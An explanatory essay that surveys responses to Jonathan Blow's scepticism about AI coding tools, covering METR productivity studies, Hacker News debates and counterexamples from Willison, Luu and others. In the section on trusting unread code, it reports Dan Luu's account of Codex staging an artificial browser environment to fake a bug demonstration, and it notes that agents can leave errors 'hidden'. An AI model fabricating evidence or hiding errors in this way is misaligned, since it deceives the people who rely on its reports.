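# Responses to Jonathan Blow's criticism of AI coding tools and hype

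## What Blow said about AI coding

Jonathan Blow, the American game designer and programmer who made the puzzle games *Braid* (2008) and *The Witness* (2016), has publicly disputed claims about how well AI writes software. Some programmers respond that ordinary software isn't held to his standards. Others point to working programs written with AI, or suspect that he is judging by old tools or is attached to old ways of working. A fair number agree with him. His recorded comments on the subject are few and short, and much of the argument about him concerns views that other people have attributed to him.

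Blow tends to build his own tools. *Braid* and *The Witness* each run on a custom game engine. Towards the end of work on *The Witness*, he lost patience with C++, the programming language his studio, Thekla, was using, because he thought it made development much harder than necessary. In September 2014 he gave a talk on Twitch about whether games needed their own language. He considered two newer languages, Go and Rust, but decided he wanted something else and began designing it under the codename Jai. He estimated that a language made for games could cut development time by at least 20% and make programming more enjoyable.

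Blow's third game, *Order of the Sinking Star*, began as a small engine test for Jai, according to PCGamesN's *Ten years in the making, Jonathan Blow's new game breaks all the rules*. It grew into a game with as many as 1,500 puzzles, made by a team of about ten people, and came out on 8 October 2026 after more than ten years (Takahashi, 2026, *How Thekla created Order of the Sinking Star with 1,500 puzzles*). A couple of years before the release, the studio had been in danger of running out of money, and it took on a publisher, Arc Games. Blow therefore had reason to want a faster way to write code.

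However, he was pleased with Jai, the language he had built. He said in MonsterVine's *Order of the Sinking Star Interview* that it "made programming a lot more fun", and gave its very fast iteration speed as the simplest reason. He added that no other language's design had ever been refined through use on a commercial-quality video game.

### The tools in dispute

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code to produce text or code on request. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay from April 2026, a programmer prefers this term to "AI", arguing that "AI" is vague and that nearly everything contentious about AI in programming stems from LLMs.

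A programmer can use an LLM by asking it for code, pasting the code into a project, running it, and returning with any error messages. A coding agent is an LLM set up to handle that loop itself, reading files, editing code, running it and correcting its own errors over many steps. Running the code matters because LLMs make things up, and errors in a program, unlike those in an essay, often cause visible failures. Clive Thompson, who spoke to more than 70 developers for the New York Times Magazine, reported that they "tether their A.I.s to reality" by demanding that the agents test the code. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, told Thompson that programmers "have it easy" in this respect, and reproduced Thompson's passage about testing (Willison, in *Coding After Coders*).

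They certainly have it easier, but a test covers only what somebody thought to check. A program can pass every test and still be slow, or too tangled to change safely a year later.

Vibe coding means having an AI write software and not reading the code it produces. *What my dad taught me about AI coding in the 90s* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, describes it as spending little time saying what you want and no time reading what came back, and predicts that the resulting software won't last long, if it works at all. A programmer who reads every line an agent writes is not vibe coding, so a complaint about vibe coding may not apply to them. Blow doesn't specify in his recorded remarks which practice he means.

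As of February 2026, only invited programmers could use the Jai compiler, the program that turns Jai code into something a computer can run, so LLMs have probably had little public Jai code to learn from. They would probably do worse in Jai than in a language with millions of public examples, at least until someone gave them the documentation and plenty of code to read. Blow's daily work may therefore not show these tools at their best, though he doesn't give this as a reason for his criticism in any of the remarks that follow.

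### His remarks, from late 2025 to October 2026

Someone who thinks AI coding is oversold may mean that the code is bad, that the time people report saving is not actually saved, or only that executives and enthusiasts exaggerate. These complaints are separate, since mediocre code can still save a company money and people can still make absurd claims about good code. Blow's remarks address some of them much more than others.

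*Jonathan Blow on Programming Language Design*, a podcast of an hour and 42 minutes from November 2025, has no chapter heading about AI, though his views on AI coding would have fit naturally there. The headings cover memory safety, the performance of software over the years, and the risk of depending on other people's code. Blow may still have mentioned AI in passing.

Around the same time, Blow explained to PCGamesN why people had to make the game's puzzles by hand instead of leaving them to procedural generation, in which an algorithm produces a game's content. He said a good puzzle is about an idea, and "the procedural generator doesn't really know what those ideas are". He then added, "at least not with current technology". The remark is about puzzle design, and a procedural generator need not be an LLM, so it is not evidence of what he thinks about generated code. It does show that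 he tied his judgement on this question to the technology of the day.

Blow's clearest statement, from March 2026, was about a post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had thanked the programmers who wrote "extremely complex software character-by-character" and said the effort involved was already hard to remember. Blow wrote, "This is such a completely different reality from where I live". He said it was difficult at this point to say anything meaningful about it at all.

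The software developer Michael Tsai placed the two posts one under the other in *Grief and the AI Split* (2026), a collection of quotations that he published on his blog on 18 March. Tsai does not say whether Blow was replying to Altman directly. Blow was probably replying to Altman's post or reposting it with a comment, since the post fits Blow's "this" very well, but Tsai's arrangement does not confirm it. The collection includes no answer to Blow from Altman or anyone else. Three readers left comments about layoffs and retraining, craftsmanship giving way to automation, and who controls software, but none mentioned Blow.

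Blow's posts could not be read on X, so all the evidence for them is second-hand. The text of the March 2026 post comes from Tsai's copy. Blow has streamed and given talks for many years and may well have said more about AI coding than these sources contain. Programmers who argued in October 2025 that his standards are untypical attributed sweeping opinions to him, but these are opponents' summaries rather than his own statements.

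In March, Blow disputed the assumption behind Altman's thanks, which was that people no longer write complex software by hand and are already forgetting the effort it took. At the time, Blow and about ten colleagues were finishing a game they had been working on for a decade, in a programming language of their own. He was complaining about hype that describes the present in a way that doesn't match his experience. He didn't judge the quality of generated code in that post or estimate how much time it saves.

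The post offers only a slight argument, and Blow more or less concedes this when he says that it is hard to say anything meaningful. Altman could be right about most programmers even if the world he describes looks foreign from one studio. But his claim was about "extremely complex software", and a custom engine, a new language and a very large game written in it arguably fit that description. If agents were not yet writing programs of that sort in March 2026, Altman was wrong about the kind of software he had chosen to discuss. Blow's post doesn't establish that they weren't, but it does identify the kind of project one would have to check.

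Tsai places Blow's two posts in a collection whose theme comes from an essay by the programmer Les Orchard about grief among developers. Orchard describes two camps, people who love the craft and people who want to make the thing go. Both did the same work every day, so nobody could tell them apart until AI gave them different choices to make. The technology writer John Gruber replies that the gap between good and bad programmers is old and that AI is widening it, making the best more clearly the best and letting the worst produce far more rubbish. Neither is responding to Blow. I think he fits badly among the grieving developers, though readers who come to his posts after Orchard's and Gruber's will be inclined to put him there.

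 Grief presupposes that the loss has happened, and Blow's complaint is that he doesn't see it happening around him.

Gruber also says some good programmers don't use AI because they object on philosophical grounds, the tools don't suit their current project, or they haven't put in the time to learn them. Any of these might be true of Blow, but Gruber doesn't say so, and Blow gives no reason in his two lines.

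Some people who don't sell LLMs held a view similar to Altman's. On *Lenny's Podcast* in November 2026, Willison (2026) went through a software engineer's responsibilities, such as judging what is worth building and making it fast and secure, and said that only the ability to type out the code was "sort of fading away". His view of typing code is close to Altman's, but his tone is very different. Willison credits his speed with agents to his engineering skills, and has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software fit for other people to use. Like Altman, he was not discussing Blow.

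In the interviews, Blow makes no claim about the time other people report saving with AI. He did tell MonsterVine that the team at Thekla had cut between half and two-thirds of the puzzles it designed, and that some levels went through more than 12 revisions. Much of the decade evidently went into deciding what was good enough to keep. If, for example, writing code took a third of the work on a ten-year game and an agent halved that work, the project would still take a little over eight years, even though a programmer could truthfully report working twice as fast.

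The most recent evidence is a single sentence by Takahashi from October 2026, the week after the game came out. He writes that Blow is not a fan of AI technology, even if it could help him port the game's code to a new platform more easily. Porting, or adapting a finished program to run on a different machine, ought to suit a coding agent rather well because the existing version shows what the new one should do.

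The sentence is Takahashi's paraphrase, and it is unclear whether Blow or Takahashi supplied the example of AI making porting easier. If Blow conceded this and still didn't want AI, his objection can't be simply that the tools don't work. Otherwise, the sentence only confirms that he dislikes AI.

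## The October 2025 dispute over whether his standards are typical

In October 2025, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued about an article that presented Blow as a critic of AI coding. Their comments neither name the article nor quote Blow, so his position has to be inferred from what they say. One admirer understood Blow to mean that no current LLM is good enough, and responded that LLMs can write production code, meaning code that runs in a product people use. The article had probably reported that Blow denied this. Another programmer called the take fair and complained that the headline had removed its nuance. If the take was Blow's, his view was more qualified than the comments suggest.

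### The argument from untypical standards

The admirer describes Blow as a famously picky engineer who works on very hard, low-level problems and was dissatisfied with existing programming languages. Unsurprisingly, LLMs don't satisfy him either. The admirer guesses that 99.99% of the engineers on Hacker News would also fail to meet his standards. That figure is rhetorical, but if almost everyone fails a test, an employer can't tell from an LLM's failure whether it is worse than the engineers they already employ.

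The admirer has worked at start-ups, large companies and game studios. The code there included physics and audio programming that only a handful of colleagues could understand, and crude software that customer service teams of thousands depended on to create and edit database records. Bad code written by people earns a great deal of money, and the admirer thinks LLMs already write far better code than many real products contain. *Grief and the AI Split* quotes a similar remark by CM Harrington, that most software development was "slop" before AI. The remark appears a few lines above Blow's March 2026 post but doesn't mention him.

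The admirer then concedes that they wouldn't have a current LLM write a low-level game engine in C, or work on low-level database code or the Linux kernel. Blow writes game engines, so he and the admirer seem to agree about the work he does. They differ, at most, over whether his experience is a guide to everyone else's. Nothing in the exchange shows that Blow claimed it was, and he doesn't claim it in his later post about "where I live".

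The admirer also conflates two reasons for discounting Blow, his fussiness and the difficulty of his work. If Blow were merely fussy, a less demanding studio could be happy with an engine written by an LLM. But the admirer, who is relaxed about bad code, wouldn't let an LLM write one either. Difficulty is therefore the more important reason, and Blow's complaint is informative about a whole class of software.

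Some programmers doubt that his problems are so hard. In a separate Hacker News discussion about game engines, one argued that *The Witness* has to keep track of orders of magnitude less than *GTA: San Andreas*. On this view, Blow's way of working suits a lone programmer or a very small team and limits what they can make. He would still be atypical, but because his projects are small.

### Broken code and maintenance cost

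One respondent rejected the comparison with bad human code, saying that terrible code in a real product at least works, whereas the vast majority of what their LLM had generated did not. They didn't say which LLM they had used or what they had asked it for, so this one person's experience is hard to generalise from.

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers suggests a subtler problem. Code that was "almost right but not quite" was the top frustration for 66% of respondents, and 46% didn't trust AI output, according to a review of research on AI and productivity (Dubach, 2026). Nearly correct code can be worse than broken code, because a programmer notices at once when a program won't run.

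The respondent's better argument was about the effort of changing, extending and repairing software after it first works. People write software because they expect to change it. If they didn't, they could burn the program onto a chip and it would run faster. Terrible code makes every change slower, riskier and more expensive. The respondent was happy for people to vibe code programs they would throw away within a few years, but expected them to regret vibe coding anything meant to last.

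*LLMs Can't Code*, a 2025 blog post, contains a good example of code that is hard to change. The blogger examined a JavaScript Battleship game written by Claude, Anthropic's LLM, and saw no reason it wouldn't run. The five ships in a standard fleet cover 17 squares. Claude's program keeps a list of the ships, but it stores the number 17 separately and uses it to decide when a player has lost. Someone playing the original version wouldn't notice this, but if a programmer adds a ship to the list, the game ends too early, and if they remove one, it never ends. Correcting the 17 fixes only the first game, because the reset button's code has its own copy of the number and brings the bug back.

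Programmers were still making the maintenance argument in 2026, though about LLMs in general rather than in defence of Blow. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) accepts that creating code has become much cheaper, but sees only three cases in which nobody needs to read it: proofs of concept, personal software and cyber attacks. George Hotz, a programmer and hacker, tried various models and tools for six months, partly on his project tinygrad. He concluded that they produce prototypes quickly but fail on the fine details, according to The Decoder (2026).

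Mario Zechner, who created the coding tool Pi, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that software had become "very, very buggy compared to before". Millions of people use Pi, and Zechner uses AI for the drudge work in his own projects, so it is hard to attribute his complaint to hostility toward AI.

The admirer could fairly have responded that bad human code is also expensive to maintain, and companies pay for it anyway. Settling the matter would require tracking the cost of changing LLM-written and human-written systems over several years. Nobody in the exchange offered such figures, and in October 2025 few systems written largely by LLMs can have been old enough to provide them. The maintenance argument still has obvious force for Blow, who had spent a decade on one engine and language.

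### An hour or two a day

The programmer who thought the headline lacked nuance took a middle position. They said that generating a lot of poor code quickly is sometimes useful, and that LLMs can write decent code when the job is simple and common. But they got more from AI on supporting work: accessibility checks on web pages, documentation, debugging screens, build problems, and finding out how a library works without reading its manual. They estimated that AI saved them one to two hours a day in total, which they called significant but hardly a tenfold speed-up. They also remembered a UK government study with similar results, but had no link to it.

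One to two hours is 12.5–25% of an eight-hour day, which would be an implausible saving if it all came from typing code faster. Dubach cites Software.com's monitoring of 250,000 developers, in which the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day. Even an LLM that wrote all of that code instantly would save the median developer less than an hour. The commenter's figure is more believable because most of their savings come from other tasks, and for the same reason it barely conflicts with Blow's view. He could find an LLM useless for writing an engine and still find it somewhat useful for documentation.

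### The 19% slowdown

Someone replying to the admirer went much further, claiming that every study so far had shown LLMs not to be useful and that it was bad faith to say otherwise. They based this on two results, a 19% fall in developers' productivity and a 95% failure rate for company projects that use LLMs. The UK government study was already a counterexample, if the other commenter remembered it correctly.

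The 19% comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 paper by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for an average of five years. The developers picked jobs from their own to-do lists and split the large ones into pieces that would take an hour or two, which made 246 tasks in all. The researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

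The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, AI had increased the time by 19%. At these rates, a task that would take 60 minutes without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken 48.

This is good evidence because the tasks were real and the ones that allowed AI were chosen at random. The developers may have been free to do "AI-allowed" tasks by hand, and if so, those who could tell when AI was helping should have been no slower. But the 16 developers were a small and unusual group, experts changing large, mature programs they already knew well. Some told the researchers that the tools did worse in more complex environments. In these respects they resemble Blow far more than they resemble someone writing a simple database program for a customer service team. The study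 therefore supports a sceptic who works on the kind of code Blow writes, but it has little bearing on the admirer's claim about ordinary business software.

The commenter's estimate of "one to two hours" is a saving of 12.5–25%, which would cut a 60-minute task to between 45 and 53 minutes. The developers in Becker's study wrongly believed they had saved a similar amount. The commenter may still be right, but someone who is losing time can sincerely report a saving of this size.

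The passages quoted in *LLMs Can't Code* suggest how this happens. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of them read every line it wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand. People probably remember the AI producing code more clearly than they remember checking it, and they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

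Self-reports and measurements can also differ without either being wrong. A developer who chooses when to use AI may use it only where it works, and may count an hour "saved" on documentation they would otherwise never have written, but a trial of coding tasks measures neither effect.

Mike Judge, a programmer and early adopter of AI coding, was worried enough by the METR result to time his own work with a modified version of its method. He was slower with AI by a median of 21%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and he reckoned he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting. But he concluded that if AI had doubled his speed, it would already have been obvious. Judge also asked why, if developers had become so productive, there was no flood of new software. His charts of iOS apps, Steam games and GitHub projects, which stop in 2025, showed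 no sudden rise.

### The 95% failure rate

The other statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. The report covers generative AI of all kinds rather than coding specifically. It puts company spending at $30–40 billion and states that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". The researchers surveyed 153 leaders, carried out 52 interviews and analysed more than 300 publicly known AI projects.

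The unit changes as people repeat the figure. In the summary, it is 95% of organisations. According to a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), 5% of pilots, or trial projects, are "extracting millions in value", and the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. The headline of Estrada's Fortune newsletter, *MIT report* (2025), described 95% of pilots as "failing", and on Hacker News the figure became 95% of projects with LLMs.

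A project with no measurable effect on profit hasn't necessarily failed. If a company's programmers each saved an hour a day and spent it fixing old bugs, the benefit might not appear in its accounts for years. Fortune (2025) reported that the same research found workers at more than 90% of companies using personal chatbot accounts for their daily tasks, often without permission. Only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The 95% figure covers formal investments, so it excludes this use. A summary of the report attributes the poor returns to problems of learning and integration, not to the quality of the models. The figure is therefore very weak support for Blow, because he and his critics disagree about what the models can write.

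### What METR measured next

METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools from February to June 2025 and no longer presents it as a guide to the effect of current tools. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with more developers and the latest tools. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), that experiment's results are an unreliable signal of the tools' current effect.

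The experiment required developers to do some tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to. Some also held back tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Others ran several agents at once on different tasks, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a very useful measure.

METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who returned from the original study, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) rightly objects to posts that presented the 18% as a finding that AI now boosts productivity.

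Still, the missing tasks probably make AI look less useful than it was, because they include some that developers expected AI to help with. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25%, still far from a doubling of speed, for the developer who seemed to gain the most.

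People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.3 times, though at about that time METR was measuring a slowdown among the experienced developers in its earlier study. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. METR's staff, who probably had the earlier study in mind, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

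The table applies METR's figures to a task that takes 60 minutes without AI.

| Source | Kind of figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' belief afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Measured | 71 minutes |
| METR, from August 2025 | Measured, returning developers | 49 minutes (range 37–65) |
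| METR, from August 2025 | Measured, new recruits | 58 minutes (range 51–65) |
| METR survey, 2026 | Self-reported median | 20 minutes |

Google's figure is closer to the measurements than to the survey. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, has put the gain in engineering speed at 10% across more than 100,000 developers, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?*. The gain varied widely by task. Ryan Salva, a senior director of product at Google, told the newspaper that some work, such as writing a simple test, had become tens of times faster, while major changes were slower. AI was writing not quite half of Google's code, compared with nearly all of the code at the start-ups whose founders the reporter interviewed. Start-ups have little old code to protect, whereas Google's developers, like Blow, mostly change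 existing programs that must keep working.

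## Counterexamples, and the charges of outdated testing and status-quo bias

Unlike an average speed-up, a working example can show whether an LLM is able to write a particular kind of program. Hardly anyone seems to have given Blow a named example, although there may be replies on X, where he posts, that nobody has copied elsewhere. The replies that have been copied don't include any software, and there is no sign that Blow answered them.

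The most direct charge of outdated testing dates from early 2026. On Damus, a social media app, someone asked jb55, who had been posting about coding agents, about Blow's views. jb55 doubted that Blow had tried the latest models, said they were now good enough to pair program with, and joked that with their help he might finish his game "in less than ten years". jb55 was only guessing about what Blow had tried, and the joke leaves out how much of that decade went into designing and discarding puzzles. The admirer in the October 2025 dispute, who also named Blow, blamed Blow's unusual perspective rather than old tools.

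The person who asked the question attributed to Blow an argument that might still hold after a new release. The argument is that LLMs "just spit words" and will never make really good software, unlike an AI that was as native to programming as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is to chess. Such an AI could write perfect assembly, the very low-level code close to what a processor runs, and nobody would need human programmers. This is a stranger's summary and may be loose. If it is accurate, Blow expects a machine to replace him eventually, which is an odd belief for someone who is merely attached to writing code by hand.

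A third user, codonaft, pointed to research in which a model learns from experience with coding problems, roughly as AlphaZero did with chess, instead of from the usual datasets. This is a better reply than jb55's because it addresses the reason given. AlphaZero didn't need human examples because the rules of chess determine who has won. Tests can play a similar role for code, since a program either passes them or doesn't. But no rule determines whether a program will be easy to change in five years, so I expect this kind of training to improve correctness sooner than maintainability.

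### What the working software refutes

Until the autumn of 2026, games were a poor choice of counterexample. According to Hugging Face's *VibeGame* (2025), people found that vibe coding a game "kind of works, at first" but breaks down as the project grows. In *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game*, a beginner describes giving up on a game after about 40 hours and concludes that current models can't build more than prototypes. In August 2026, Willison asked Claude Fable 5 for a game about a raccoon heist. The result looked like a game but played really poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a better one, but it was dull after 90 seconds.

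Willison (2026) recounts in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* that a strategy game of his bored him, so he told Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to make it "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. By late October he had four games that he had enjoyed and whose code he had never looked at. The smallest, *Tree Appreciator*, took a single prompt. The player has to spot the differences between two computer-generated trees. *Emberwick* began as a demonstration of an engine for a fantasy role-playing game, in which a wall turns transparent when the player walks into a building. Willison then asked for hills, basements joined by tunnels, and a cave with a sleeping troll.

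So an LLM can make a game that someone enjoys, and the beginner's conclusion about prototypes looks outdated. Willison adds that he isn't well versed in game design.

The games are much weaker evidence about the kind of work Blow does. All four run in a web browser, and for *Tree Appreciator* and *Emberwick* Willison asked for three.js, an existing library that handles most of the difficult parts of drawing 3D scenes. The developer of a custom engine has to write that code. The games were also only weeks old, so they can't show how much work it takes to maintain such code for ten years. *Tree Appreciator* also doesn't contradict Blow's remark that a procedural generator doesn't know what the idea of a puzzle is, because its trees vary but the idea is the same every time.

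Older programs make better counterexamples. Marco Arment, who develops the podcast player Overcast, was known for writing functions himself instead of using existing libraries, because he wanted to understand his code thoroughly. Blow would probably sympathise with that approach. Arment now uses coding agents enthusiastically, and chipotle (2026), in *Is there a 'right amount' of AI?*, infers from this that Overcast now contains code generated by Claude. chipotle, an AI sceptic who has switched between Overcast and a rival for about a decade, had just gone back to Overcast, partly because the rival had always been buggier.

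Willison's own tools are another case. Over three weeks in November 2026, he used Claude Fable 5.2 to release three versions of Datasette and five of a second project that addressed problems he had been thinking about or putting off for several years.

These examples are hard to reconcile with a claim that LLMs have nothing to contribute to software that has to last. But Arment and Willison knew their programs thoroughly before they used agents on them, and it's too early to know whether the new code will be hard to change. Willison distinguishes this work from vibe coding. He says he still relies on 25 years of experience, and that building lower-quality software faster is bad.

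### Trusting code that nobody has read

Dan Luu, a programmer who began his career at the chip company Centaur, goes further than Willison and is comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed. He knows that agents can be unreliable. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu (2026) describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex first named a change outside the dates he had given, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. Luu asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Luu was still suspicious, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand. He found that Codex had set up an artificial browser environment to produce a fake failure.

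Luu jokes that a human who did this would be fired immediately, and says he responded by using agents more. His confidence comes from testing. At Centaur, about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines generated new tests, mostly by random methods, and the rest repeated old ones. Engineers reviewed code only when someone wanted a second opinion, yet the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu thinks typical software companies, which rely on review, ship bugs perhaps a thousand times as often.

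This is strong evidence against the view that code can't be reliable unless a second person reads it. It's weaker evidence about agents, because Centaur's designers wrote their code themselves and presumably understood it. Random testing also works best when there is an independent way to tell whether the output is right. A chip's specification defines what each instruction must do, and parts of a game engine can be checked in much the same way, but there is no specification for whether a jump feels right.

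Luu also gives Blow's side some support. He says it has never been easier to reach a given level of quality, yet software seems worse than ever. If so, the tools may be capable of more than most people get out of them, and a critic who looks at the software around him could think poorly of both the software and the tools.

### Whether Blow judges by old tools

The fabricated video came from a model that Luu remembers as GPT-5.0 or 5.1, in 2025. Someone could therefore discount the story by saying, as jb55 said about Blow, that things have changed since.

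Willison dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes both as incremental improvements, but ones that made the companies' error-prone coding agents dependable enough for everyday work. Before then, Willison didn't use Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, every day because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster. With Opus 4.5, the result was generally right without correction. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) says that he and many others spent December experimenting and were ready to use agents for their actual work by January.

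Not everyone noticed the same improvement. In a Hacker News discussion of *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* in May 2026, one commenter wondered how much of the "inflection point" was marketing, since the latest OpenAI models still struggled when asked to vibe code a game. Another said the big change for security researchers came in the spring of 2026. These accounts are compatible, because an agent can become dependable at one kind of work long before it is any good at another. Willison now counts three inflection points in a year, and dates the one for games to September and October 2026.

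The view that Hacker News users attributed to Blow in October 2025 came before all of this. It concerned agents that Willison, an enthusiast, didn't yet find reliable enough for daily use. The public had no better tools then, so if Blow was wrong, it wasn't because he had missed them. His remark about procedural generation dates from around the time of the change, but it was about puzzles.

Blow's March 2026 post, by contrast, came nearly four months after Opus 4.5, and Takahashi's sentence about Blow's dislike of AI came seven months after that. To show that Blow was still judging by old tools, a critic would need to know what he had tried in between, and jb55 didn't claim to know that. Blow doesn't report testing any tool in the March post.

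People could use this charge to dismiss any criticism. With three inflection points a year, a sceptic would have to repeat their tests every four months or so, and an enthusiast could always reply that the newest model is different. That reply is sometimes correct. In September Willison told an audience that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human, and within weeks he had changed his mind. It would be fairer to expect critics to say which model they used and what they asked it to do. Blow's recorded remarks don't include either detail.

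### Persson's change of mind

Markus Persson, the creator of *Minecraft*, kept condemning AI coding well after November 2025. In January 2026 he called it "an incredibly bad idea" and said that anyone who supported it was "either incompetent or evil". He thought programming was about logic and had nothing to do with typing. In mid-July he was still posting "Reject AI". By late August he was sharing his chat logs and conceding that it might be "time to eat some crow", according to The News International's *Minecraft's creator went from 'reject AI' to vibe coding* (2026).

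Trouble with hiring seems to have first moved him. In late July he said he was struggling to find talented programmers, and reasoned that he would feel less guilty about firing a chatbot than a person. Within days he was finding real uses for Claude and asking, half in jest, whether he could still mock vibe coders now that he was one. The newspaper doesn't say what Claude did for him or mention any finished software.

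Persson's reversal in July therefore mainly undermines his own accusation of incompetence or evil, since he presumably doesn't think it applies to him. It doesn't affect his argument about logic, because he could still believe that someone who directs an agent has to work out what the program should do.

Persson's explanation of his earlier hostility is more telling. After somebody said that using AI to build games was depressing, he admitted that his opposition had been a way of suppressing the issue and holding on to what made him unique. By his own account, a famous game programmer opposed these tools for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked, which makes it more believable that another might. But Blow has said nothing of the kind about himself.

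### Status-quo bias

John Allsopp argues that expert resistance generally has this kind of cause. *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions* (Allsopp, 2026) borrows from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued in 1962 that fields advance when one set of basic assumptions replaces another. The people who resist the replacement are often the most accomplished, because their expertise rests on the old assumptions. They treat results that don't fit as curiosities until there are too many to ignore. Allsopp thinks experienced programmers did this with AI when they called early tools "spicy autocomplete" and dismissed chatbots as toys. He quotes several engineers but names none, because he says he is interested in the reasoning and not the individuals. His essay appeared on 2 March, 16 days before *Grief and the AI Split* reproduced Blow's post, and it isn't a reply to Blow.

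Allsopp's main example is a technique that the programmer Geoff Huntley calls Ralph Wiggum. A short script gives a coding agent a prompt, then keeps returning the agent's output to it with the same prompt until the program passes its tests. No human reviews the code. Allsopp puts the cost at about $10 an hour, compared with about $150 for a developer, and argues that by the old assumptions the technique couldn't produce working software.

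A sceptic needn't accept that last step. It isn't surprising that a program sometimes succeeds when it can make thousands of attempts and check them against good tests. A sceptic can also accept that the result works and still ask how fast it runs and who will be able to change it. The hourly prices add little to the argument unless an hour of each buys the same amount of usable software.

The larger difficulty is that experts also resist new ideas that turn out to be wrong. Most physicists rightly rejected cold fusion, the 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. If accomplished people resist both good and bad revolutions, we can learn little from their resistance about which kind this is. Blow's remark about "a completely different reality" and Altman's remark both sound like Kuhn's idea that the two sides of a revolution see the world differently, but we can't use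 that idea to determine which of them sees it correctly.

The charge of status-quo bias also fits Blow poorly, because he abandoned his industry's standard programming language and spent years building a replacement. He does have something to lose, since a language that makes programming more fun is worth less if people stop programming. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

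The other side has interests at stake too. Altman's company sells coding agents. Web Directions, which published Allsopp's essay, organises conferences and advertised an AI Engineer event in Sydney on the same page. Willison's blog carries sponsorship from companies that sell AI code review and services for agents. None of this shows that Willison didn't enjoy his games, and dismissing his reports because of it would be as silly as dismissing Blow because he likes writing code.

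Some people oppose AI coding tools for reasons that don't depend on what the tools can do. A group of Independent Games Festival jurors had refused to vote for any game made with generative AI, and the studio House House responded by disclosing that it had "sparingly" used LLMs on difficult technical problems and bugs in its game *Big Walk*. According to chipotle, the jurors called programming a creative discipline whose labour deserves respect, and objected to training models on people's past work without their consent. More capable models wouldn't resolve those objections. Blow hasn't said he dislikes AI for a reason like this, but if he does, neither jb55's advice nor Willison's games would do much to address it.

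### Ewerlöf's defence of reading the code

Perhaps the strongest current defence of a view like Blow's comes from Ewerlöf, a heavy user of these tools, in a September 2026 essay that doesn't discuss Blow. Ewerlöf says he adopted LLM coding tools early and has built his own software for running them. He argues that creating code was never the main expense, and that most of the cost of software lies in maintaining it and keeping it reliable, secure and able to grow.

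Ewerlöf says that how closely someone must read the code depends on how much risk they can tolerate. A script for personal use can fail without much harm. Where a mistake can kill people or lose a great deal of money, somebody has to be accountable, and a company can't punish an AI. People also can't answer for a system they don't understand, or repair it when the AI fails to. The risk also rises with the number of users and how tightly the system's parts depend on one another.

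By this standard, the case for reading every line is much stronger for Blow's compiler than for a puzzle game. Every program written in Jai depends on the compiler, so one subtle error could spread to all of them. The case isn't obvious for a puzzle game, because a crash mostly loses the studio some goodwill.

Luu would presumably reply that heavy testing does more for reliability than reading does, and Centaur's record supports him. Ewerlöf would have to answer that when a test fails, someone must find the cause in code that nobody has understood. An agent may find it, or it may produce a convincing account of the wrong cause, as Codex did for Luu. Ewerlöf makes a related point when he says that agents feed errors back to the model until most of them are "solved or hidden".

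He is less convincing when he predicts that coding will be one of the last things the current generation of LLMs takes over. He reasons that faulty logic breaks a program, whereas a reader may forgive a vague essay. But those failures also let an agent discover its mistakes and try again. By November 2026 Willison doubted that he would ever go back to typing most of his code by hand.

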